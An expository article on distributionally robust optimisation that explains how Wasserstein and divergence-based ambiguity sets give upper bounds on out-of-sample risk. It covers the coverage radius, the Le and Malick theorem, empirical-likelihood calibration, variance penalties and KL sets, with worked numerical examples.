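# Distributional robustness and its links to generalisation and adversarial robustness

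## Wasserstein sets as upper bounds on out-of-sample risk

A machine-learning model is trained to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), selects the model with the lowest average loss on the n training samples. This favours models that happen to suit those samples, so the selected model's average loss tends to be lower than its risk, meaning its expected loss under the distribution P that generated the data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead trains a model against the worst distribution in a chosen set, called the ambiguity set. If this set is a Wasserstein ball, DRO can correct ERM's optimism by minimising an upper bound on the risk. The centre of the ball is the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each sample. The ball contains every distribution that can be reached by moving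 probability mass over a limited average distance. Training minimises the robust risk, the largest expected loss over the ball. If the ball is large enough, the robust risk is at least the true risk with high probability, with no added error term. A bound of this kind is exact, and the case for Wasserstein DRO as a theory of generalisation rests on it. Nearly all the difficulty is in determining how large the ball has to be.

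### The coverage argument

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, gave the bound a proof of two lines. They work with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the radius r is large enough for P to lie within r of the empirical distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever P does lie in the ball, P is one of the candidates for the worst case, and the largest value over a set cannot be smaller than the value at one of its members. So, for every loss function f,

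max { E_Q[f] : Q in the ball } ≥ E_P[f].

If P is in the ball, the worst-case risk over the ball is an upper bound on the out-of-sample risk for all losses simultaneously. Ordinary generalisation bounds for ERM include a term that grows with the size of the model class, since a richer class is more likely to contain a model that fits the sample well by chance. This bound needs no such term. It holds however the model depends on the data, even if the optimiser stopped before finding the best model. To use it, we only need to compute the worst-case risk of the model the optimiser returned, or bound that risk from above.

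It remains to find an r that makes the event likely. For this Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turn to a concentration theorem that Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, had proved. The theorem needs light tails, roughly an exponentially fast decay of P far from the origin, which any distribution on a bounded set satisfies. For data of dimension d (other than 2, where the formula is slightly messier) and r up to 1, the probability that P lies further than r from the empirical distribution is at most

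c₁ exp(−c₂ n r^max(d,2)),

with constants c₁ and c₂ that depend on the dimension and the tails. Setting this equal to δ and solving for r gives the radius that guarantees coverage:

r = ( log(c₁/δ) / (c₂ n) )^(1/max(d,2)).

The radius tends to zero as n grows. If δ also falls at a suitable rate, such as exp(−√n), and the loss is sufficiently continuous and grows no faster than linearly, the minimal robust risk converges to the lowest achievable true risk. The certificate is therefore tight in the limit, and it is valid at every sample size.

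### The price of coverage

The problem is the exponent 1/d, which makes the coverage radius shrink slowly when d is large. With n = 10,000 samples in d = 10 dimensions, the radius is 10,000^(−1/10), or about 0.4, up to constants, whereas the usual statistical rate n^(−1/2) would give 0.01. Halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 10²⁰ samples.

A better proof of coverage would not help much, at least not for every P. Fournier and Guillin consider the uniform distribution on a cube. If the cube is divided into about n small cubes, each with a side of about n^(−1/d), then half of them contain no sample, with a probability that does not vanish as n grows. A fixed share of P's mass in each empty cube is at least a distance of order n^(−1/d) from the nearest sample and has to be moved at least that far. The distance between P and the empirical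 distribution is therefore at least of order n^(−1/d).

The empirical distribution can converge faster when P does not fill the space. If P puts half its mass on each of two points, the empirical distribution gets only the proportions wrong, by about n^(−1/2), so the 1-Wasserstein distance shrinks at that rate in any dimension. The rate for real data presumably falls between those for the two points and the cube, but nobody can estimate the exponent from a dataset reliably enough for a certificate.

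The coverage radius is still in use. Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, tune the step sizes of gradient methods on a sample of n optimisation problems, guarding against the worst distribution of problems in a 1-Wasserstein ball. They encode a run of K steps as a list of inner products and function values, whose length q grows like K². For ten steps of a method on smooth problems, q is already 89. Their guarantee then uses a radius of order n^(−1/89), apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term. At that rate, a million samples shrink the radius only to about 0.86 of its starting value. They remark that the bound "can be conservative for large K", and in their experiments they select the radius by cross-validation. The theorem therefore covers the algorithms they trained only if the selected radius is at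 least as large as the theoretical one.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had also recommended choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping, and they gave three reasons for thinking their own formula too cautious. The constants in the concentration theorem are loose, so the probability that P lies outside the ball is much lower than δ. The formula also doesn't adapt the radius to the observed sample, which would use the data more efficiently. The third reason, which turned out to matter most, is that the robust optimum may still be a valid upper bound when P is outside the ball.

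### Coverage is a stronger condition than the bound

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality shows how strong it is to require that P lie within r of the empirical distribution. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between their expectations over all functions with slope at most 1, so the requirement means that the averages of *every* such function under the two distributions differ by at most r. In ten dimensions these functions include very jagged ones, such as the distance to the nearest training sample, which is zero on the training data and positive everywhere else. A learner who fits a linear model or a network of fixed size will never use most of them. For any single bounded function, the sample average misses the expectation by about n^(−1/2), whatever the dimension of the data.

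For example, let the loss be linear, f(ξ) = ⟨θ, ξ⟩, where θ has length 1, and let the data range over all of d-dimensional space. The worst distribution within distance r shifts every sample by r in the direction of θ, so the robust risk is the sample average of f plus r. This is at least the true risk for every θ exactly when the sample mean lies within r of the true mean. If d = 10 and each coordinate has variance 1, the two means typically differ by about √(d/n), which is 0.03 for n = 10,000. So a radius slightly above 0.03 is enough to bound the true risk for all of these losses at once, even though P, if it spreads over all ten dimensions, lies far outside the ball.

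For the argument to work, the worst case over the Wasserstein ball must raise each loss the learner might choose by more than sampling error lowered it. Sampling error is about n^(−1/2), so a radius of similar order should be enough if every loss in the class rises appreciably when the data move.

### Calibration by the optimality condition

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, were early critics of the n^(−1/d) prescription, which they considered unsuitable for modern problems with many covariates. They asked about the best parameter instead of whether the ball contains P.

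In linear regression, the best parameter β* satisfies the first-order condition that (Y − β*ᵀX)X has expectation zero under P. Many other distributions satisfy the same condition. Blanchet and colleagues define the profile function at β as the least transport cost, here an average squared distance, from the empirical distribution to any distribution under which β is optimal. They set the radius of the Wasserstein ball to the (1 − δ)-quantile of the profile function at β*. With probability 1 − δ, the ball then contains at least one distribution under which β* is optimal, so the set of parameters that are optimal for some distribution in the ball is a confidence region for β*. This region always contains the solution of the robust problem.

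It costs far less to reach the nearest distribution that satisfies d equations than to reach P itself. In their example the robust problem coincides with the square-root LASSO, a form of penalised regression, and the penalty weight is the square root of the radius. Under regularity conditions they obtain the weight

(π/(π − 2)) · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/(2d)) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. For n = 10,000, d = 10 and δ = 0.05 the weight is about 0.077, constants included. With d = 1,000 it rises only to about 0.11. On simulated and real data the rule performed about as well as cross-validation, and it spares the user from refitting the model for many candidate weights.

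This guarantee concerns β*, though, and is not quite the certificate that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn intended. Even if a ball contains a distribution with the right optimum, the robust risk of some models may not exceed their true risk. The method also relies on large-n limit theorems, except in its high-dimensional analysis of the square-root LASSO.

### From linear models to general losses

Exact bounds with a radius of order n^(−1/2) were first proved for linear models, where the worst case has an explicit formula. The usual reference is a 2019 paper by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues. It keeps the parameter vector away from zero, because a linear model with all weights at zero ignores its inputs. Moving the inputs then doesn't change the loss, so no radius is large enough to compensate for an unrepresentative sample. Rui Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally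 Robust Optimization* (2022) extended the rate to much broader classes of losses, but with extra error terms that disappear only if the radius goes to zero.

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the error terms. They use the 2-Wasserstein distance, the square root of the least average squared distance (with a factor of one half in their version). They prove that, with high probability, the robust risk is at least the true risk for all losses in the class, provided the radius lies between a lower limit of order n^(−1/2) and an upper limit that hardly depends on n. Earlier asymptotic results imply that the lower limit has the best possible order. The proof assumes a convex and bounded sample space, losses with two well-behaved derivatives, and an average squared gradient that stays above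 zero across the class. This last condition generalises the requirement that the weights stay away from zero. Their main theorem also assumes a growth condition near the points where each loss is largest. They can drop this condition, but the upper limit on the radius then becomes less explicit.

### The theorem of Le and Malick

Differentiability twice over rules out a great deal, including any network with ReLU activations. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, prove an exact bound without it. Their setting has these ingredients:

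- The sample space is a compact metric space. For data in ordinary space this means closed and bounded.
- The cost c(ξ, ζ) of moving mass from ξ to ζ is continuous, never negative, and zero only when ξ = ζ.
- The losses are continuous and form a compact class F in the maximum norm. The entropy integral I of the class, which measures how many clearly different losses it contains at each level of resolution, is finite.
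- A constant called the critical radius, ρ_crit, is positive.

Write R̂(f, ρ) for the robust risk of f when the ball surrounds the empirical distribution and its radius, in units of transport cost, is ρ. Under these hypotheses there is a number λ_low > 0 such that, whenever n > 16(α + β)²/ρ_crit² and ρ > α/√n, the inequality

R̂(f, ρ) ≥ E_P[f] for all f in F

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With M for the largest absolute value that any loss in F takes, the constants are

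α = 48 (M + 1/λ_low)(I + 2/λ_low) + (2M/λ_low) √(2 log(2/δ)),

β = 96 I/λ_low + (4M/λ_low) √(2 log(4/δ)).

The rate does not depend explicitly on the dimension of the data. For a model with p parameters in a bounded set and a Lipschitz loss, I is finite and proportional to √p. These conditions cover least squares, logistic regression, support vector machines, k-means and most neural networks.

The proof starts from a dual formula. For any centre Q, the robust risk equals the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of

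λρ + E_Q[φ(λ, f, ξ)], where φ(λ, f, ξ) = max over ζ of { f(ζ) − λ c(ξ, ζ) }.

The variable λ can be read as a penalty on transport. An adversary may move a sample from ξ to any ζ, and receives the loss there minus λ for each unit of transport cost. At the minimising λ, the adversary uses exactly the budget ρ. The formula replaces a search over all distributions in a ball with a search over one number, which is why the dimension drops out.

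The next step is to bound the optimal dual multiplier λ away from zero. When λ is close to zero, the adversary moves every sample to a point where the loss is greatest, and the average transport cost is at least ρ_crit by definition. A radius ρ well below ρ_crit does not allow this, so the optimal λ must be larger. Le and Malick show that, with high probability, a single lower bound λ_low holds for every loss in F as long as ρ ≤ ρ_crit/4 − β/√n. This is the hard part of the paper, because φ has kinks and the average transport cost can therefore jump as λ changes. The proof uses nonsmooth analysis and the compactness of F to show that this cost still approaches a value of at least ρ_crit as λ falls to zero.

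With the price bounded below, concentration does the rest. Write E_n for the average over the n samples. For every λ ≥ λ_low,

λρ + E_n[φ] = λ ( ρ − (E_P[φ] − E_n[φ])/λ ) + E_P[φ].

The fraction inside the bracket is a sampling error divided by λ. It depends on the loss f and one extra number, λ, so the family of functions to control is barely larger than F. Standard concentration results keep the fraction below α/√n simultaneously for all f and all λ ≥ λ_low. Without a lower limit on λ, the fraction could become arbitrarily large, which is why 1/λ_low often appears in the constants.

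Taking the minimum over λ on both sides, and writing R(f, ρ) for the robust risk with the ball centred on P itself, one arrives at the chain

R̂(f, ρ) ≥ R(f, ρ − α/√n) ≥ E_P[f].

The last inequality again follows from coverage, which is automatic here because a ball around P always contains P. The sampling error is absorbed by a small reduction of the radius. The argument works for ρ between α/√n and ρ_crit/4 − β/√n, and the condition on n ensures that such a ρ exists. The bound also holds for larger radii because the robust risk cannot decrease as the ball grows.

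Practitioners often add an entropy term to the transport problem to smooth it and speed up computation. Le and Malick extend their theorem to this case, but the guarantee is no longer exact, because the robust risk bounds only a proxy for the true risk. The regularised cost of transporting P to itself is not zero, so P can fall outside a ball centred on P, and the last step of the argument fails.

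### The critical radius

The upper end of the range deserves as much attention as the lower one. Le and Malick define

ρ_crit = the minimum over f in F of E_P[ least cost of moving ξ to a point where f is largest ].

Suppose the data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the class contains only the loss f(ξ) = ξ, and the cost is plain distance. The loss is greatest at 1, and the average distance to 1 is one half, so ρ_crit = 0.5. The true risk is also 0.5. With the ball centred on P, the robust risk is 0.5 + ρ until ρ reaches 0.5. At that radius the adversary can move all the mass to 1, so the robust risk stays at 1 for any larger ρ.

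An upper bound on risk is uninformative if it equals the largest value the loss can take, such as a bound of 1 for a loss that never exceeds 1. Once ρ reaches ρ_crit, at least one loss in the class has a robust risk around P equal to its maximum over the whole sample space. When the ball is centred on the data instead, the same happens with high probability once the radius reaches ρ_crit + α/√n. Azizian and colleagues define their critical radius in the same way for squared distance and interpret it as the point where the problem starts to degenerate. The exact bound stays formally valid beyond that point because it becomes trivial. The radius must therefore exceed α/√n and stay well below ρ_crit, so a certificate is informative only if n is large enough to leave room between the two.

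Le and Malick also limit how far the robust risk can overshoot. If n > 16α²/ρ_crit² and ρ ≤ ρ_crit/4 − α/√n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the robust risk R̂(f, ρ) is at most R(f, ρ + α/√n) for every f. When the cost is a distance to the power s and all losses have slope at most L, this gives

R̂(f, ρ) ≤ E_P[f] + L (ρ + α/√n)^(1/s).

Together with the exact bound, this limits the trained model's excess risk, which is how much worse it does under P than the best model available. The trained model's true risk is at most its robust risk, which is at most the best model's robust risk. That in turn exceeds the best model's true risk by no more than the last term above. Both bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For a radius just above α/√n, the excess risk is then at most of order n^(−1/2) when the cost is distance and n^(−1/4) when it is squared distance.

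### Units of the radius

Radii from different papers can't always be compared directly, because some papers state the radius as a distance and others as a transport cost, which is the distance raised to a power. Le and Malick state it as a cost, so if the cost is squared distance, their 1/√n corresponds to a distance of n^(−1/4). Azizian and colleagues state it as a distance, so their 1/√n corresponds to a squared-distance cost of 1/n. The later paper calls its result similar to the earlier one, and the formulas look alike, but at n = 10,000 the required radii, both measured as distances, differ by a factor of ten.

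| Result | Unit of the stated radius | Order as stated | Order as a distance | Distance at n = 10,000, constants dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, coverage, d = 10 | distance | n^(−1/10) | n^(−1/10) | 0.4 |
| Blanchet and colleagues, square-root LASSO, d fixed | cost (squared distance) | n^(−1) | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| Azizian and colleagues | distance | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
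| Le and Malick, cost = distance | cost | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| Le and Malick, cost = squared distance | cost | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | 0.1 |

Fournier and Guillin also state their rates as transport costs. For squared distance in fewer than four dimensions, their expected cost between P and the empirical distribution is of order n^(−1/2), the same order that Le and Malick need. With that cost, Le and Malick's theorem improves on the rate required for coverage only in four or more dimensions, and in four dimensions only by a logarithmic factor.

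The last row of the table differs from the row for Azizian and colleagues because the proofs bound the dual multiplier λ differently. If the gradients of the losses do not vanish, λ grows like 1/r as the radius r of the ball shrinks. Dividing the sampling error by λ then gives a term of order r/√n, which is smaller than r² once r exceeds a multiple of 1/√n. Le and Malick use only the fixed lower bound λ_low, so their term remains of order 1/√n.

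Suppose the data lie in two separate clusters, and a continuous loss equals 0 on and around one cluster and 1 on and around the other. The sample will get the proportions of the clusters wrong by about 1/√n. Small movements of the data do not change the loss, so the adversary can make up the shortfall only by moving about 1/√n of the mass across the gap. The transport cost of this is of order 1/√n whatever power of the distance one uses. Including losses of this kind therefore requires the slower rate in distance.

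### The size of the constants

The rates compare only orders of magnitude in n and omit the constants, which are large. If, for illustration, the loss bound M, the entropy integral I and λ_low all equal 1 and δ = 0.05, then α is 48 · 2 · 3 plus about 5.4, or roughly 293. At n = 10,000 the smallest certified radius is about 2.9, which exceeds the critical radius in most problems of this scale. A radius of 0.1 requires (293/0.1)² samples, about 8.6 million. That also satisfies the separate condition n > 16(α + β)²/ρ_crit² if ρ_crit = 1, which requires about 2.6 million samples, but not if ρ_crit = 0.5, which requires more than 10 million.

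Even then the certificate may be loose. With ρ = 0.1, α/√n = 0.1 and losses of slope at most 1, the overshoot bound allows the robust risk to exceed the true risk by up to 0.2 when the cost is distance and by up to about 0.45 when it is squared distance, which is nearly half the range of a loss between 0 and 1.

The inputs to this formula can be worse for actual models. As λ_low approaches 0, α grows like 1/λ_low², so the required number of samples grows like 1/λ_low⁴. For logistic regression with squared distance, Le and Malick derive an explicit lower limit on λ_low. This limit is about 0.015 if the data lie in a ball of diameter 2 around the origin and the parameter vectors have length 1. If we keep M and I at 1 for simplicity, α could be as large as 440,000, and a radius of 0.1 would need about 2 × 10¹³ samples. This is the worst case their formula allows, and the true requirement is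 probably far smaller.

Since I grows like √p, where p is the number of parameters, the smallest certified radius grows like √(p/n) once p is large. The bound therefore depends on the dimension of the model rather than that of the data, as ordinary bounds for ERM do. For a network with more parameters than training samples, the certified radius may be far above the critical one even when all the hypotheses hold. Le and Malick list the constants as a limitation of their work and suggest exploiting the structure of particular models to sharpen them.

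Comparing the 293 with the 0.4 from the coverage argument would be unfair, because the 0.4 leaves out its own constants, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe as loose. The newer theorem clearly proves a better rate in high dimension, but neither result gives numbers of much practical use at ordinary sample sizes. Le and Malick leave efficient ways of choosing ρ to later research.

The natural alternative is to bound the risk with a held-out set. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 samples not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the risk by the held-out average plus 0.012, with 95 per cent confidence. This upper bound is tight, though its explicit error term means it is not exact in the sense used here. It also applies to a model trained by Wasserstein DRO with a cross-validated radius, provided the samples were not used in the cross-validation either. However, it covers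 only the distribution P. For a radius r above its lower limit, the bound of Azizian and colleagues holds simultaneously for every distribution Q whose squared 2-Wasserstein distance from P is at most r(r − r_n), where r_n is of order n^(−1/2).

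## Divergence sets as upper bounds on out-of-sample risk

The simplest way to prove that the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball bounds the true risk is to show that the ball contains P. This is usually impossible for φ-divergence sets, the other main family of ambiguity sets. A φ-divergence compares two distributions by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the same outcome, regardless of the distance between outcomes. In its restricted form, a divergence set around the data contains only reweightings of the n samples, so an adversary can change the samples' weights but not their values. Such a set cannot contain a continuous P at any radius, because every reweighting puts all its mass on n points and P gives those points probability zero.

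The robust risk can still bound the true risk, because the set only needs to contain a reweighting whose expected loss is at least as high as P's. Reweighting can also put more weight on groups where a model performs poorly, but it doesn't change the inputs, so it cannot represent adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail.

### The worst reweighting

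Take one fixed model and write z_i for its loss on sample i, z̄ for the average of these losses and s² for their variance. The adversary chooses non-negative weights w_i that add up to 1. The chi-square divergence between these weights and the equal weights 1/n is

(1/n) Σ (n w_i − 1)²,

and the ambiguity set contains all weights for which this is at most ρ/n. The radius is therefore a divergence, neither a distance nor a transport cost. Some authors put a factor of one half in front of the sum, which halves the ρ that describes the same set.

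Let u_i = w_i − 1/n be the change in the weight of sample i. The changes add up to zero, and the constraint becomes Σ u_i² ≤ ρ/n². The reweighted loss is

Σ w_i z_i = z̄ + Σ u_i (z_i − z̄).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most the length of the vector of changes times the length of the vector of deviations, or (√ρ/n) · √(n s²) = √(ρ s²/n). The adversary reaches this limit by making each change proportional to the deviation of the loss from its average:

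w_i = (1/n) (1 + √(ρ/n) (z_i − z̄)/s).

As long as none of these weights is negative,

robust risk = z̄ + √(ρ s²/n).

Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors on 100 samples, so its 0–1 loss (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) has mean 0.2 and variance 0.16. With ρ = 2.706, the adversary raises the weight of each error from 0.01 to about 0.0133 and lowers the weight of each correct answer to about 0.0092. The robust risk is 0.2 + 1.645 · 0.04, or 0.266. This is the usual one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit for the error rate.

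The formula overestimates the robust risk when a few samples have losses so far below the average that their weights would turn negative, because the adversary cannot set a weight below zero. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, prove that the overestimate is at most Mρ/n when the losses have range M. In the example the formula is exact, since a weight would turn negative only at an error rate above 97 per cent.

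They were interested in the set partly for computational reasons. The robust risk is a maximum of weighted averages of the loss, so it is convex whenever the loss is. Adding √(ρ s²/n) directly to the average loss gives a sum that is hard to minimise, because the variance of a convex loss is in general not convex in the model's parameters.

### Calibration by empirical likelihood

Art Owen's theory of empirical likelihood, which dates from 1988, explains why the bound works although P is outside the set. Ask how far the weights must move to give the loss some chosen mean μ. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, and again if no weight turns negative, the least divergence is (μ − z̄)²/s². The set therefore contains a reweighting with the true mean loss exactly when

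n (E_P[z] − z̄)²/s² ≤ ρ.

The left side is the square of the t-statistic. As n grows, its distribution tends to chi-square with one degree of freedom, for any P under which the loss has a finite, positive variance. A two-sided 95 per cent interval requires ρ = 3.841. An upper bound alone fails only when the true mean lies above it, so the 90 per cent quantile, 2.706, is enough for the same coverage. Blanchet and colleagues calibrate Wasserstein balls in the same way, but with transport cost instead of divergence and the true optimum instead of the true mean.

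*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) extends this to all divergences that are smooth near equal weights. Near those weights, every such divergence agrees with the chi-square divergence up to a constant factor, so the choice among them hardly affects the bound in large samples.

Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured how conservative the bounds become when a divergence set must contain the whole true distribution. He simulated a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand, with 30 observations of a demand that can take k different values. To contain the true distribution with 95 per cent probability, the set's size must be based on the 95 per cent quantile of a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. At k = 20 this quantile is about 30,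 and the resulting interval for the expected loss is 2.8 times as wide as with 3.841, the quantile for one degree of freedom. For one fixed order quantity, the interval from the larger set contained the true expected loss in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 runs at k = 5 and in all of them from k = 10 upwards. The interval with one degree of freedom contained it in about 94 to 95 per cent of runs for every k. For a continuous demand, where the set has zero probability of containing the true distribution, the interval with one degree of freedom contained the true expected loss in 91.9 per cent of runs with 20 samples and in 94.4 per cent with 80.

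The guarantee is asymptotic, and no choice of ρ makes it an exact bound at a given n. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.02 makes no errors on 100 samples with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Every reweighting of those samples then has risk 0, however large the radius. More generally, no reweighting can give a risk above the largest loss in the sample.

### From one model to a class

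The calibration with one degree of freedom holds for a model fixed in advance, but a learner picks a model after seeing the data. For a class of 1,000 models, requiring each bound to fail with probability at most 0.05/1,000 raises √ρ from 1.645 to about 3.89 and ρ to 15.1. With s = 0.4 and n = 10,000, the margin grows from 0.0066 to 0.0156. For m models, √ρ grows roughly like √(2 log m). The coverage argument had removed the size of the class from the bound, but the bound now depends on it again through the radius.

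This correction is wasteful when the models resemble each other. Lam instead sets ρ to a quantile of the largest squared t-statistic in the class, which he estimates from the correlations between the losses. He proves that the resulting bounds hold for all models at once, again in the limit of large n. He assumes that the class is Donsker, which roughly means it is simple enough for the central limit theorem to apply to all its losses simultaneously. A class with finitely many bounded parameters is Donsker if the losses change at a limited rate with the parameters.

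Lam tested whether the upper bound held for 20 order quantities at once, with continuous demand. With a radius of ρ = 3.841, it held for all 20 in only 84 per cent of runs with 20 samples and 90 per cent of runs with 80. For a single quantity, the figure approaches 97.5 per cent as the number of samples grows. With Lam's larger radius, the bound held for all 20 quantities in between 94 and 97 per cent of runs.

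Lam also has to exclude models whose loss is nearly constant under P, because reweighting the samples can raise the expected loss only if the loss differs between them. A transport adversary instead relies on the loss rising when the data move. The two-cluster loss that slowed the rate for Wasserstein balls therefore does not slow it for divergence sets, since the adversary only has to raise the weight of the worse cluster by about 1/√n.

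Duchi and colleagues prove a theorem in which one degree of freedom suffices for a whole class of models. It concerns the lowest robust risk that any model in the class attains. With ρ = 2.706 and a unique best model, this robust risk is at least the *best achievable* true risk with a probability that tends to 95 per cent. The trained model's true risk is higher than the best achievable. In a smooth problem with few parameters, the difference is of order 1/n, which is negligible beside a margin of order 1/√n, but with as many parameters as samples it could easily exceed the margin.

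Coverage also depends on having a unique best model and independent samples. If two models share the lowest risk and their losses are uncorrelated, the limiting coverage drops to 0.95², about 90 per cent, because both bounds must hold. If the samples come from a Markov chain whose correlations double the variance of the average loss, a nominal 95 per cent interval covers the best achievable risk only about 83 per cent of the time.

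Duchi and Namkoong prove a finite-sample bound that holds simultaneously for every model in a class. With the divergence defined without the factor of one half, a model's true risk is at most its robust risk plus 11Mρ/(6n) and a small discretisation error. The radius ρ must grow with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models, which scales as p log n for models with p parameters.

The constants are large here too. For 1,000 models, losses between 0 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires a ρ of about 210. With s = 0.4 and n = 10,000, the total margin is 0.097. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each of the 1,000 models, gives a margin of 0.022 without using the variance. At n = 1,000,000, the robust bound is tighter than Hoeffding's only for models whose loss has a standard deviation below about 0.13.

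### When the variance penalty speeds up learning

A bound that is tight for models with steady losses can still help in choosing between models. Duchi and Namkoong show that, with high probability, the true risk of the model with the lowest robust risk is at most

min over θ of { R(θ) + 2 √(ρ Var(θ)/n) } + Cρ/n,

where R(θ) and Var(θ) are the mean and variance of the loss under P for parameter θ, and C is a constant. If the best model's loss has a variance near zero, the square root disappears and the excess risk is of order ρ/n. ERM also achieves this kind of rate when the best risk is near zero, because a loss between 0 and M has a variance of at most M times its mean. The robust method needs only the variance to be small. A best model whose loss is always close to 0.3 would do.

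Their example of a real gap in rates between ERM and the robust method is a median problem. The data take the values −1, 0 and 1, with probability δ = 1/√n for 0 and the rest split evenly, and the loss is |θ − x| − |x| for θ between −1 and 1. The risk is δ|θ|, so the best choice is θ = 0, where the loss is always zero. ERM picks θ = 1 when more than half of the samples equal 1, and θ = −1 when more than half equal −1. For large n, one of these happens in about 32 per cent of samples, and the excess risk is then 1/√n. With ρ = 6 log n, the robust method has an excess risk of at most 45 (log n)/n, with probability at least 1 − 4/n.

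That guarantee falls below 1/√n only once n reaches about 330,000, but the method itself works at much smaller n. At θ > 0 the loss is −θ on samples equal to 1 and θ on all others, so its standard deviation is close to θ. The robust method therefore moves away from 0 only if the majority for one side exceeds roughly √(ρ/n). Even with ρ = 2.706, this happens in under 1 per cent of samples when n is large. Duchi and Namkoong call the setting contrived. Subtracting |x| from the loss does not affect ERM, but it removes the remaining variance at θ = 0.

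The variance penalty can favour a steady loss over a lower one, and another of Duchi and Namkoong's examples can be read as evidence against the method. Let the data be B with probability (1 + δ)/2 and −B otherwise, with loss |θ − x|. The optimum is θ = B. At θ = 0 the loss is always B, so its variance is zero, but the risk is δB higher than at the optimum. For δ = 1/√n, ERM selects θ = −B in about 16 per cent of large samples, with an excess risk of 2δB. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the robust method almost always avoids this mistake. With ρ = 2.706, however, it selects θ = 0 in about three-quarters of samples, and a normal approximation puts its average excess risk at 0.74δB, more than double the 0.32δB for ERM.

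In smooth problems with a unique optimum, ERM and the robust method both have excess risk of order 1/n, but the robust method has an additional term. This term is proportional to ρ and grows with the rate at which the standard deviation of the loss changes around the best parameter. In linear regression with a correct model and normal noise, that rate is zero, so the robust method does no better or worse than ERM. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021) argues more broadly that ERM cannot be beaten.

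Duchi and Namkoong simulated a problem at the opposite extreme, and they acknowledge that its design favours their robust method. They used a quadratic loss in 50 dimensions with a random linear term that vanishes at the optimum v. With 100 samples and noise of size 1, the mean excess risk was 0.042 for ERM and 0.0076 for the robust method. With 1,000 samples, it was 0.0042 for ERM and zero up to rounding error for the robust method. The standard deviation of the loss is proportional to the distance from v, so the robust method's penalty has a kink at v that keeps the solution there.

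### KL sets and the decay of disappointment

All these results concern the performance of a given divergence set. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) instead fix the guarantee first and then choose a method that provides it. A method uses the data to estimate the expected loss of the chosen model. Out-of-sample disappointment is the event that the model's true risk exceeds this estimate. Among methods whose probability of disappointment decays at least as fast as e^(−rn) for every possible P, they look for the one with the lowest estimates.

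Their assumptions are stricter than those of empirical likelihood:

- The samples are independent, and each takes one of finitely many values.
- The set of models is compact, and the loss is continuous in the model's parameters.
- The promised value is a continuous function of the parameters and the empirical distribution.

Nothing in this list mentions a worst case or an ambiguity set. Yet the unique solution is the robust risk over all distributions Q with

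KL(P_n, Q) = Σ P_n(i) log( P_n(i)/Q(i) ) ≤ r,

where P_n is the empirical distribution and i runs over the possible outcomes. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a φ-divergence like chi-square.

By Sanov's theorem, n samples from P have an empirical distribution near another distribution P′ with probability of about exp(−n KL(P′, P)). If KL(P_n, P) ≤ r, P belongs to the set, so the robust risk is at least the true risk. The probability that KL(P_n, P) > r decays like e^(−rn), so the KL set meets the requirement.

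Suppose another method's upper bound on some model's risk is below the robust risk when the empirical distribution is P′. Then some distribution Q with KL(P′, Q) < r gives that model a risk above the bound. If Q is the true distribution, the probability of an empirical distribution near P′ decays more slowly than e^(−rn), and by continuity the bound is too low for all such empirical distributions. The method therefore violates the requirement.

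The order of the two arguments in the divergence is essential. With the empirical distribution first, Q may put mass on outcomes that never occurred in the sample, so the set includes more than reweightings of the sample. If a classifier has made no errors, the adversary can still assign a probability of up to 1 − e^(−r) to an error. At that error rate, an error-free sample has probability e^(−rn). A set of reweightings would give an upper limit of zero, and for any fixed r, the probability of disappointment would then decay more slowly than e^(−rn) if the classifier's true error rate were small enough. For n = 100 and e^(−rn) = 0.05, the KL set gives an upper limit of 0.0295, the same as the exact binomial limit.

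"Least conservative" describes the promised value, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the chosen model has the lowest true risk. Exponential decay is also a demanding requirement. The radius r stays fixed as n grows, so the promised value never converges to the true risk. For a classifier with an error rate of 0.2 and r = 0.05, it stays at about 0.34 however large n is. Van Parys and colleagues show that for small r the gap between the promised value and the true risk is proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the loss. Setting r = ρ/(2n) recovers the earlier margin √(ρ s²/n), but rn is then constant, so the probability of disappointment no longer tends to zero.

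The exponential rate also omits a polynomial factor that matters in small samples. A standard bound for k outcomes is (n + 1)^k e^(−rn). With k = 5 and r = 0.05, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at n = 1,000, but at n = 100 it is far above 1 and therefore useless.

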